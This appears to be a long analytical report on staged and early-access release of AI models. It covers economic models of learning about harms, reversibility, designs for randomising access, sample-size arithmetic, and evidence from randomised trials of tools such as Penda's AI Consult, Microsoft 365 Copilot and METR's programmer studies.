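If a system is harmless, testing it with a limited group denies its benefits to everyone else during the first period, and that loss goes uncounted. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) lists competition from countries with worse values among the reasons to speed AI up. A cautious country may therefore lose the benefits of an earlier release without preventing the harm, if a rival goes ahead.

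Users may also be better than any study team at discovering a system's uses and misuses. A study of GPT-3 planned in advance would probably have measured political disinformation and missed the other misuses that OpenAI came across. People find beneficial uses in the same unplanned way, and a programme that admits only hospitals will not reveal what the system can do elsewhere. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman accepted that the risks were real and said that the only way to address them appropriately was "to ship product and learn."

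Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, turned this intuition into a model. He was replying to Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whose model favours delay. In their model, knowledge about harm arrives with time, whether or not anybody uses the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. If that knowledge comes only from use, nobody learns about the harms by waiting. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market.

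Take an AI system that would bring $100 billion of benefits per period if everyone used it, with a 35% chance that it also does $300 billion of damage per period. Without any learning, society should refuse it, because the expected result is 100 − 0.35 × 300 = −$5 billion. But suppose that full use would reveal the damage for certain, and that society could then withdraw the system. There is a 65% chance that it turns out harmless and brings another $100 billion in the second period. If society values second-period money at 90% of its face value, full release is worth

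−5 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 100 = $53.5 billion.

On these figures, full release is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 49%. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript would give 90%, because of a sign error. The 49% follows from the payoffs in his proof.)

Gans finds that a partial release is never best here, so society should release the system to everyone or to no one. This differs from the result for the test with 1,000 users mainly because the two models make different assumptions about how quickly people learn. In Gans's model, a release to 1% of users has a 1% chance of revealing the harm, and the second 1% adds as much as the first. In the notation above, α is 1 and κ equals N. The net value of a test is then proportional to (Λ − 1)μ, which is highest when everyone has access if Λ is above 1, and when no one does if Λ is below 1. A small test makes sense only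 if people learn more from the first users than from later ones.

What a small early-access study can show depends on the harm. A trial in forty hospitals could probably show whether a coding model breaks booking systems, but not what happens to wages once every company has the model. If only full release guarantees an answer, κ in the earlier example rises to a million, and society's best test shrinks to 100 users with a 1% chance of learning anything, which is hardly worth organising. Advocates of broad release are right that a small study is a poor substitute for harms of this kind, although a gradual rollout across whole regions or industries might still teach something.

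Stein-Perlman's *Staged release* raises a different doubt, about how much there is to learn. He argued that new models usually improve only a little on existing ones, so there is little need to introduce them gradually. And if a developer tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, leaves a safety margin and monitors for attempted misuse, a staged release adds nothing, though he didn't think any company yet did all of this very well. He also expected staged release to become more important once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, so by his reasoning the case for staged release is now stronger, at least for hacking.

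### What if nobody notices the harm?

Gans's argument depends on wide use and on people recognising harm when it occurs. In his model, full adoption reveals any damage with certainty, so if a period passes without bad news, society can stop worrying.

Suppose instead that there is a 35% chance that the system is harmful, and that people would notice the harm only 20% of the time. After a quiet period, the chance that it is harmful is still

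(0.35 × 0.8) ÷ (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65) ≈ 30%.

If people would notice 90% of the time, the same lack of reports lowers the chance to about 5%. So the value of releasing a system to learn from it depends on how well someone measures the results. Measuring them is harder once everyone has the system, because no control group is left.

This weakens the case for open-ended release more than the case for broad release. A developer could offer a system to millions of people and still decide beforehand what to measure. A restricted programme that records nothing has the drawbacks of delay and few of the benefits. Marginal Revolution lists early adoption among the arguments for moving faster because it may help people learn, "especially if done selectively". Advocates of structured access also want early access to be selective.

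### Can a release be undone?

Reversibility matters more than any other assumption in these models. Gans's $53.5 billion figure assumes society can abandon a system that turns out to be harmful. If it can't, releasing the system to everyone in the same example loses $9.5 billion on average, because the $5 billion expected loss repeats in the second period. The best choice is then to release it to about 46% of potential users, which is worth roughly $9 billion. That much use gives a fair chance of noticing the harm and leaves more than half of society uncommitted.

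Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different conclusion about irreversible releases. They would allow a system without a test if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and forbid it otherwise. They model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so a test can't improve any later decision. In the models of Gans and of Koh and Sanguanmoo, people who can't take back the first step can still decide whether to take the next. These models seem closer to most AI releases, because a developer can stop adding users even though it can't make the first ones forget what they learned.

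A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with its two Mythos-class models, but it can't recall published model weights (a model's parameters). One reply to Stein-Perlman treats published weights as a separate point of dispute. Even closing every account may not undo the harm. In the Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model, a withdrawn system has no effect in the second period, but an attacker who used an AI system to write malicious code in March still has the code in June. The assumption of reversibility therefore suits a tool that slows programmers down much better than one that helps people break into networks.

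A system can also be hard to withdraw once people depend on it. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled people who copy their more successful peers, gain skill through practice and lose it when they rely on AI. In his model, a temporary advantage such as a period of low prices can leave a population relying on AI after the advantage has gone, because people have lost the skills they would need to go back. Two populations with the same level of adoption and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how skill is divided between users and non-users. These results come from theory and simulation, not measurements of real workers. But early access is often free or cheap, so a large enough programme could become harder to reverse.

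In a commentary for a general audience, Gans (2024) concluded that societies should find ways to make AI adoption more reversible, as insurance against harm. A hospital, for example, could keep its old repair process in working order during a trial by having some teams carry on without the AI system for six months. The hospital could compare these teams with the others to see what the system changed, and they would still know how to do the work if the hospital had to give up the system.

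## How can early access be randomised?

Anthropic did not choose its Glasswing partners at random, so anyone measuring the programme's effect has to find a comparison group afterwards. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws disclosed by 13 large US organisations that had Claude Mythos Preview with those disclosed by Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from using its models. The partners' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms.

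This is better evidence than the partners' own counts, but Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules and had to use weaker Chinese models. Large Western firms outside the programme would be more similar to the partners. Mosk had to end that comparison in May because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June without naming them, and they may have included some of his comparison firms.

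A lottery among similar firms in April would have given him a cleaner control group. A developer can randomise early access in at least five ways. The right one depends on whether the developer can make anyone wait and how much the participants influence each other.

### Lotteries for applicants and for whole teams

The simplest design is a lottery among eligible applicants, like the one for the 40 hospitals. The developer checks each hospital's security before the draw, so it would be willing to admit any of them. The lottery measures the effect of offering access to organisations that want the model and qualify for it. When a developer has more applicants than places, a lottery has little downside, because some applicants would have to wait anyway.

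A lottery for early access fails if the hospitals that lose don't behave like a control group. They may buy a rival's model, or stop sending data because they get nothing in return. A developer can make them less likely to stop by promising later access to those that keep reporting. Small lotteries can also produce lopsided groups, such as one with most of the university hospitals. For studies with fewer than 500 participants, Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend drawing lots separately among people with similar expertise and experience of AI.

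Randomising individual programmers within a hospital would work badly, because those with the model would put its code into the shared system and their colleagues would use it too. Cluster randomisation avoids this by assigning whole teams or hospitals. It also measures the broader effect of giving the model to everyone in a team, including the reviewers who then have more code to check. But programmers in one hospital share a manager, a budget and a codebase, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred in different hospitals.

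### Everyone gets access, in random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the model. A few clusters then switch to it at regular intervals, in random order, until all have it. This design can measure the effect of access during a rollout that will reach everyone, so it suits a developer that already plans to release in phases. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* adds that it is more efficient than an ordinary cluster trial because it compares each cluster with itself.

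The order in which hospitals get access has to be random. The hospitals that are ready first, where a developer would naturally start, are probably the best organised. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a study whose investigators decided against randomising hospital wards for ethical and logistical reasons. The paper responds that randomisation rules out a systematically biased order and makes the process more transparent.

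The main danger is that the data without the model come from earlier dates than the data with it, as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains. Suppose that 40 hospitals start without the model in month 0 and ten of them switch in each of months 1 to 4. On average, the observations without the model come from month 1 and those with it from month 3. If repair times are falling by a day a month everywhere for unrelated reasons, a simple comparison would make a useless model appear to save two days. Statisticians can adjust for the month, but a review cited by Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016) found that 67% of published stepped-wedge trials had not done so.

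Even with that adjustment, the result can be wrong if people get better with practice. Suppose the model saves a hospital nothing in its first month of use, two days per repair in its second, four in its third and six in its fourth. A common analysis, which adjusts for hospital and month and assumes a constant effect, would estimate that the model makes repairs one day slower. The error arises because the analysis partly compares hospitals that have just gained access with hospitals that gained it earlier. The earlier hospitals are still getting faster, so the new ones look slow by comparison.

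Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, also warn that estimates can be severely misleading when the effect depends on time since access. They add that the effect may instead depend on the calendar date, as it would if the developer updated the model halfway through the trial. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* makes the same criticism of the traditional analysis. The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each month of use, which requires more data.

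### When everyone already has the model

A developer can't withhold a model that is already on sale, but it can randomly encourage some people to use it. Suppose 40% of a company's programmers use a public coding model. The developer invites a random half of them to a training session, and use in that half rises to 60%. If the model saves five hours a week for each person the session persuades to use it, the invited half saves an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 hour a week more than the other half. Dividing that difference by 0.2 gives the average time saved per persuaded person, which is five hours a week.

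This design measures the effect of use on people who can be persuaded to use the model, which may differ from the effect on enthusiasts. It fails if the encouragement also helps participants in some other way. For example, if the training teaches a trick that saves everyone half an hour, dividing by 0.2 adds two and a half hours to the model's apparent effect. Non-users also dilute the measured effect to a fifth of its size, so detecting it takes 25 times as many participants. The same dilution occurs with any offer that people can ignore. For this reason, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of an AI tool for writing cover letters, treats its intention-to-treat estimate as a lower bound on the effect of use.

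The fifth design gives everyone the model and randomly assigns the features or safeguards each person gets. The developer may have thousands of users to assign. The design can show, for example, whether having a person approve every patch prevents enough outages to justify the delay. Anthropic could have used it to compare its scan-only service with direct prompting among customers it had vetted for both.

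For the same reason, the design can't show what the model itself does. Users may also get round a strict filter by borrowing a colleague's account. If one version has a better layout as well as a different safeguard, the study measures the combined effect of both, so Kelly and colleagues recommend identical interfaces apart from the feature under test.

### How many participants are enough?

A standard formula gives the number of independent participants for each group:

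n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d².

Here d is the smallest effect the study should be able to detect, in standard deviations of the outcome. z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% significance level. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.25, or about 63 per group.

In the hospital example, average repair times varied with a standard deviation of six days, so an effect of 0.5 is three days. Detecting it reliably would take 126 hospitals, and the developer had 40. With 20 hospitals per group and one average from each, the smallest detectable effect is

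d = √(2 × 7.84 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.89,

or 5.3 days. Even this is slightly optimistic for such small groups. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a trial in eastern Ethiopia, used the same two z values and added one extra cluster to each group.

Kelly and colleagues set a higher standard. When the likely effect size is unknown, they advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and testing at the 0.5% significance level, which takes between 167 and 296 participants per group. Few early-access programmes have that many organisations, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some teams will find their guidelines hard to meet. A smaller trial is still useful, but its developer should call the result suggestive.

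Good records can partly make up for a small sample. Suppose that each hospital reports its repair times before the lottery, and that these correlate at 0.7 with its later times. Adjusting for them removes about half of the unexplained variation, because 0.7² is 0.49. A trial with forty hospitals could then detect a difference as small as 3.8 days, instead of 5.3.

### What can 40 partners measure?

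The developer could also measure each programmer's work instead of one average per hospital. But programmers in the same team resemble each other, so a cluster trial needs more people than a trial that assigns individuals. The number of people has to grow by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people per team and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between teams. With 20 people per team and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 63 people per group then become 123, or about seven teams. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, call this the simplest approach and warn that its assumptions may not hold. It works best for teams of similar size, which is doubtful for a programme that includes both Apple and the Linux Foundation.

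Forty partners with 20 programmers each would provide 400 people per group, which would give about the same statistical precision as 205 independent people. The trial could then detect an effect on an individual's work as small as 0.28 standard deviations. If strict rules at each partner about how staff write code raised ρ to 0.2, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.43 standard deviations.

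Enrolling more people at each partner soon adds little. With ρ = 0.05, 20 partners per group provide at most as much information as 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 independent people, so the smallest detectable effect cannot fall below about 0.20, even if each partner enrols its whole workforce. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes this limit for any trial with a fixed number of clusters.

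A programme with 40 partners can measure moderate changes in how individuals work, such as the time they take to write a patch. It can also compare two models on the same pool of code. If each partner submits 50 pieces of code, and each piece is randomly assigned to be searched by the old or the new model, every partner contributes to both groups and the trial compares 2,000 searches. That would answer the question Mozilla's figures left open, although it wouldn't show whether the partners became safer.

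The same programme can detect effects on company-wide outcomes only if they are very large. It probably can't show whether hospitals benefit more than banks, since testing for such a difference takes about four times as many participants as testing for the overall effect. Effects on rare disasters are even harder to detect.

### Problems that drug trials rarely have

An AI model, unlike a pill, may change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the practitioner's team was still designing an experiment. The practitioner warned that if a model changes during a three-month study without the researchers knowing, results from before and after the change aren't comparable.

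An update during a study does less damage to the results if it reaches every user at once than if some users get it first. The comparison between the groups stays fair, but the results describe a changing service instead of one model. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. This should be easier in early access than elsewhere, because the developer controls the model and knows about the study. The developer would still have to make urgent safety fixes, but it could apply them to everyone on the same day and record them.

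Control groups are harder to preserve because anyone can open a chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers told one group of students not to use AI, had proctors note violations, and asked about AI use in an exit survey. Practitioners also suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty after the study for people who admit cheating.

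These measures can work for an afternoon in a classroom, but a hospital is unlikely to block useful websites for six months. If researchers exclude participants who cheat, they lose some of the most resourceful people from one group but keep their counterparts in the other. Kelly and colleagues would therefore make the intention-to-treat effect the main result.

People may also refuse to give up AI at all. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, found this when it repeated an experiment with experienced programmers. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. More programmers than before declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without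 AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that the data didn't reliably measure the effect of AI and probably understated its benefit.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed sets of required tasks, and randomising people instead of tasks. Randomising people would stop them from holding back tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join. An easier solution for most early-access programmes is to let the control group keep its usual tools, including other AI models. For a developer deciding whether to release the new model, the improvement over those tools is often the more useful measure.

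People also learn to use AI at different speeds. An interviewee at an AI company expected complete novices to show little uplift at first, but thought they might do well after six months of learning. Researchers can test everyone's AI skills before the lottery, use the results to balance the groups, and offer introductory training. But a trial with trained users gives some idea of the effects a model may have once people are used to it, while a trial with untrained users shows its effects in the first weeks. One practitioner complained that people often confuse the two when they judge whether a model is safe to launch.

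Participants nearly always know whether they have the AI system, so their expectations can affect how they work. For example, programmers who expect a new model to be brilliant may try harder with it. Researchers can still hide the groups from graders by removing identifying details from the code patches and shuffling them before grading. Blinding participants is more realistic when everyone uses a model through the same interface and the randomisation is between two versions.

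The last problem is interference, where one participant's access changes another participant's results. Glasswing's partners promised to share what they learned, and in May Anthropic made sharing easier. Suppose access saves a hospital five days per repair, and the fixes that hospital shares save two days for each hospital still waiting for access. A trial would then measure a benefit of three days, even though the model saved five days in one group and two in the other.

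Interference can also come from people outside the study. Mosk found that independent researchers who had previously searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it once the programme began, while their reports about other companies' software rose roughly two-and-a-half-fold. More independent researchers also received credit for flaws in Chinese products, which were his main comparison. If those flaws would otherwise have gone unreported, the difference between the two groups understates how much the model helped its users.

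Practitioners suggested separating the groups by schedule or location. A developer can also assign all the organisations that share code to the same group. But if the 40 hospitals bought their software from eight suppliers, the lottery would have only four clusters in each group, and researchers could detect only a very large effect. It would also be wrong to forbid hospitals from warning each other about a dangerous flaw. It is often better to record each shared finding and who used it, so that researchers can estimate how much the waiting group gained.

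### Trials take weeks and releases take days

An AI company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In a post for METR, one of the organisers of a trial with the research group Active Site describes the difficulty of fitting a randomised trial into that time. Their trial randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory biology with or without a language model for eight weeks. During those weeks, developers launched four new frontier models.

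The organiser doesn't think every release can wait for a trial, so the post proposes pooled trials, perhaps twice a year, that test several models together. Each new model would still go through faster tests such as benchmarks, and the trials would show how far those tests can be trusted. If a trial finds that novices with a model succeed no more often than novices without one, a later model with a similar benchmark score is probably less worrying than one that scores much higher. Benchmark scores are a weaker guide when a model scores far above any tested in the trials, or when so many models get top marks that the benchmark no longer separates them.

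Skilled staff are harder to find than money. Setting up the biology trial took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the post's figures for two leading biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place, and companies could share the bill. When evidence is needed constantly, the post suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and add models as they appear.

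The proposal depends on developers being able to reverse a release. If a trial in June shows that a model released in March needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them unless it has published the weights. According to the post itself, the proposal also fails if even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. Since safeguards take months to build, developers would have to start on them before the results come in.

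Some trials are much faster. In August 2024, the Chinese technology company Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to work with or without an AI agent. The trial lasted 17 days and covered 680,676 chats, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial of an AI assistant with 5,940 of the company's newer customer service workers. Alibaba could run these trials quickly because it already had the workers and the records, and because a customer's complaint takes far less time to resolve than a security flaw.

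In both cases Alibaba gave the system to all the workers the day after the trial ended. That left hardly any time to analyse the results, so the trials can't have had much influence on the decision to launch. A developer that wants a trial to affect its release has to leave time to analyse the results first.

Limited release can provide that time. Glasswing had been running for seven months by November, nearly four times as long as the biology trial. A developer that already plans to restrict a model for several months could run a lottery in the first month and study slower effects in the twice-yearly trials.

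### A protocol for an invented programme

Suppose a developer has a new model that repairs security flaws, and 150 hospitals apply for early access. The developer's protocol for randomising access could fit on a page.

| Part | What the protocol says |
|---|---|
| Question | Over 16 weeks, does the offer of the model help hospitals repair serious flaws faster than the tools they would otherwise use? |
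| Eligibility | A hospital must have its own software team, pass a security check, hand over its repair records for the past 12 weeks, and accept the lottery before the draw. Of the 150 applicants, 120 qualify. Hospitals that share a software team enter as one. |
| Groups | An outside statistician pairs hospitals by size, past repair time and experience with AI, then draws one from each pair. Sixty start now and sixty start after 16 weeks. All of them may keep their other AI tools. |
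| Model | The version stays fixed. If the developer has to make an urgent safety fix, it applies the fix to every user on the same day and records it. |
| Outcomes | The main outcome is the average number of days to repair serious flaws that outside bodies announce in software used by both groups. The secondary outcome is the number of serious flaws each hospital finds in its own code, as confirmed by reviewers who don't know its group. Both groups report outages on the same form. |
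| Logging | Hospitals log every repair, outage and finding they share, and every AI tool they use. The developer logs how often each hospital uses the model, but collects no patient data. |
| Stopping rule | An independent panel reads the logs every week. It suspends access for all hospitals if code from the model causes two outages that interrupt patient care, or if anyone uses a hospital's account for an attack. |
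| Publication | The developer registers this plan before the draw and publishes the results within 60 days of the end, whatever they are. The main analysis keeps every hospital in the group it drew. Details of unrepaired flaws stay secret until someone has fixed them. |

With 60 hospitals in each group, and the same variation and correlation as before, this trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.9 days at the stricter 0.5% significance level. The developer would allow another four weeks for analysis before deciding on general release.

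The main outcome counts only flaws that outsiders announce, so both groups have the same list to repair. It leaves out flaws that the model discovers by itself. Hospitals with the model would probably find more flaws that are hard to repair, so including these could raise their average repair time even if they had become faster at every kind of repair.

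## What have randomised studies of AI access found?

In early 2025, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, ran a rollout much like the invented hospital programme. Penda had built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what clinicians type into patient records for mistakes. A green tick means the tool found no problems, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red pop-up stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The users were clinical officers, who treat most primary care patients in Kenya and have three years of training and a year's internship.

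### Half the clinicians in each clinic

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran in "shadow mode", checking every visit and storing its alerts without showing them to anyone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare what clinicians did when they saw a red alert with what their colleagues did when a red alert was hidden from them. A usage log can't provide this comparison because it covers only people who have the tool.

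The first month, an induction period, exposed two problems that testing before deployment had missed. One was that the tool slowed down so much when many clinicians used it at once that its advice came too late to be useful. Penda's staff discovered this by sitting with clinicians while they worked, which they could have done without randomisation. They rewrote the software so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average.

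The other problem was that clinicians were ignoring the alerts. At the start, clinicians with the tool left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as the control group, who couldn't see the alerts. Without the control group, Penda might have assumed that the tool was already preventing most mistakes. Penda began coaching clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against their peers. The rate then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group.

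To measure the quality of care, 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the seven weeks after the induction period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. During the induction month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily have been chance, so a one-month study would have found little benefit.

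The main weakness is that the doctors judged notes instead of patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the control group. A clinician who asked a patient the right question but didn't write down the answer could look careless, so some of the improvement may have been in note-taking rather than care. The doctors also often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

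Patients reported no clear difference. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That gap could be chance, and around 60% of patients never answered. The clinicians were much more enthusiastic. Of those with the tool, 37% didn't answer a survey, but everyone who did said it had improved the care they gave.

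### A second trial of the same tool

Four days after the rollout ended, another group of researchers began a trial to find out whether patients got better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

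Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at another, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. The adjusted estimate mostly compares clinicians who worked at the same clinic.

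In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. There were fewer failures than the researchers had expected, which made the trial less precise.

Experts again preferred the notes written with AI, which had 74% higher odds of containing an appropriate diagnosis. The second trial largely confirmed Penda's finding about documented care, but found no measurable effect on patients over two weeks. One reason may be that clinicians still didn't follow much of the advice. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, experts considered 92% of the advice fully or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases.

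The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* mentions only below its title that the tool had no significant effect on patients. Both statements are accurate, but the announcement could give readers a more favourable impression than the trial's results do, because the researchers had named treatment failure as their main outcome in advance.

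Individual stories about the tool can be more persuasive than either trial. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), Njeri, a clinical officer, said AI Consult helped her catch a baby's possible heart defect that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist then confirmed the defect.

Njeri's story is compatible with the trial's result. A baby sent home with an undetected heart defect might well seem fine for 14 days, so the trial could have missed the benefit she describes. Her story shows one way the tool can help, but not how often it does, or how often an alert distracts a clinician from something else. Njeri also can't know what she would have done without the tool.

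### Microsoft's lottery for Copilot licences

During the early rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Word, Microsoft capped licences at 300 per firm. Firms that joined an experiment gave out at least 50 of their licences by lottery, and needed about twice as many volunteers as there were licences in the lottery. The volunteers who had to wait for a licence served as the control group.

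In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months. Workers with an AI licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those without one, from a starting point of 11.7 hours. They answered about as many email conversations as before. Their time in meetings and the number of documents they finished didn't change, although the experiment measured documents less precisely.

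The 1.3 hours is the intention-to-treat effect, which includes people who hardly opened Copilot. The same paper also gives a saving of 3.6 hours for regular users. The researchers used the same division as in the hospital example, and the two figures imply that the licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users:

1.29 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours.

This calculation assumes that everyone else with a licence saved nothing. That is doubtful, because 80% of workers with a licence used Copilot in the second half of the experiment. The estimate for regular users therefore probably includes time that occasional users saved. The paper's abstract divides the savings among the whole 80% and reports two hours a week. For a firm deciding how many licences to buy, 1.3 hours is the safest number, because the firm also pays for licences that people don't use.

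Workers given a Copilot licence by the lottery spent as long in meetings as those without one. Someone with only the usage logs might have concluded that Copilot helped most in meetings, because workers used it more in Teams than in any other application. Workers with a licence may have taken better notes or listened more closely, but the experiment didn't measure this.

The average also hides differences between firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper covering 56 firms, found that meeting time rose significantly at as many firms as it fell.

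The experiment's main weakness is that hours spent on email don't measure productivity, since workers may have used the time they saved well or badly. The experiment also randomised individuals, and for half of the workers fewer than 12% of their close colleagues had Copilot. A worker can change how they write emails on their own, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to cooperate. The researchers found no larger effects among workers who had more colleagues with Copilot, but even in that group only 37% of colleagues had it on average. To learn what happens when a whole department gets the tool, a firm would need to randomise departments.

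### Time savings that people estimate themselves

The UK government also tried Copilot, with about 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, but without a control group. It asked users how much time Copilot saved them and reported an average of 26 minutes a day, or 2.2 hours a week. This is more than Microsoft's 1.3 hours, but it covers all kinds of work, while Microsoft's figure covers only email.

The civil servants' answers show that they liked Copilot and believed it saved time, which matters for whether they will keep using it. But they had to estimate how long their work would have taken without Copilot. The lottery made it possible to measure that directly, in workers who didn't have it. Microsoft's data show that workers with Copilot spent less time in their inboxes, with no sign so far that they used the time saved to finish more, whereas a firm reading the government's figure might expect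 about two extra hours of work per person each week. The UK's Department for Business and Trade, which evaluated its own 1,000 licences, also found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive.

People can misjudge whether AI makes them faster or slower. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the experiment, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

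METR would have reported a substantial gain if it had relied on a survey like the UK government's, and a log of accepted code suggestions would have looked good too. The result applies to a narrow group, though. These programmers already knew their projects extremely well, many had little practice with the AI tool they used, and the models date from early 2025. The sample of sixteen people is also very small, even if each did many tasks.

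METR began a second experiment later that year. Tasks took 18% less time with AI than without it among programmers who had been in the first experiment, and 4% less among new recruits. Both estimates were consistent with AI making no difference. As described in the previous section, some programmers declined to join, and others held back tasks they wanted to do with AI.

An experiment can miss most of AI's effect if participants leave out tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and do nothing for the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the programmer leaves out three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining seven is about 7%. METR's 2025 result therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence about current tools.

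### When half as many people answer

AVA is an AI research assistant that answers questions from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports, and declines to answer when the reports don't support a conclusion. The World Bank offered it to 2,212 people and held out another 552 as a comparison group. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sustained use was associated with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week.

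Only 243 people with access (11%) and 121 people without it (22%) finished the final survey. Low response rates make any result less precise, and unequal rates can also make an effect appear where there is none.

Suppose AVA saves nobody any time. In both groups, 10% of people happen to have a quiet month and report four hours saved a week, and the others report none. In the group without access, the quiet and the busy are equally likely to answer, so the average reported saving is 0.4 hours. In the group with access, people who had a quiet month also had time to try AVA, and half of them answer the survey. Only about 7% of the others bother. The 243 responses then include about 111 people who report four hours, and the average is

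111 × 4 ÷ 243 ≈ 1.8 hours.

The survey would show a saving of 1.4 hours a week even for a tool that saved no time. The bias could also go the other way if people who found AVA useful were too busy using it to answer the survey.

Researchers can work out how much the result might be distorted if access affected who answered. If access only ever made people less likely to answer, about half of the 121 respondents without access wouldn't have answered if they had been given it. Nobody knows which half, so researchers can calculate the result once without the half that had the largest savings and once without the half that had the smallest. If savings in that group had a standard deviation of five hours, the estimate would move by about four hours in each direction, which is more than AVA's whole reported benefit.

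The estimate also relies on people's own reports of their time, and it covers only sustained users, who chose to keep using AVA and probably had more use for it than others did. There were probably few of them, since the logs contain 3,797 queries from 2,259 registered people over five months, or fewer than two queries each. At that rate, it seems unlikely that the typical person who signed up saved hours every week.

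Microsoft avoided most of these problems by taking its outcomes from records that Outlook and Teams already kept for both groups. An early-access programme could do the same with repair logs or version histories, and use surveys only for outcomes that aren't recorded. In their AVA interviews, Karnatak and colleagues still learned useful things that didn't require a control group, such as how professionals check citations and how they react when the system refuses to answer.

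### Trials where everyone gets AI

Google has run two large trials in which every participant got a chatbot and the version was randomised. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions that ran on the same model. Users of the Google Health app who wanted help before a doctor's appointment got either a plain chatbot or one of two versions that guided them through the preparation step by step. Afterwards, 74% of respondents with the guided versions felt prepared, compared with 57% of those with the plain chatbot.

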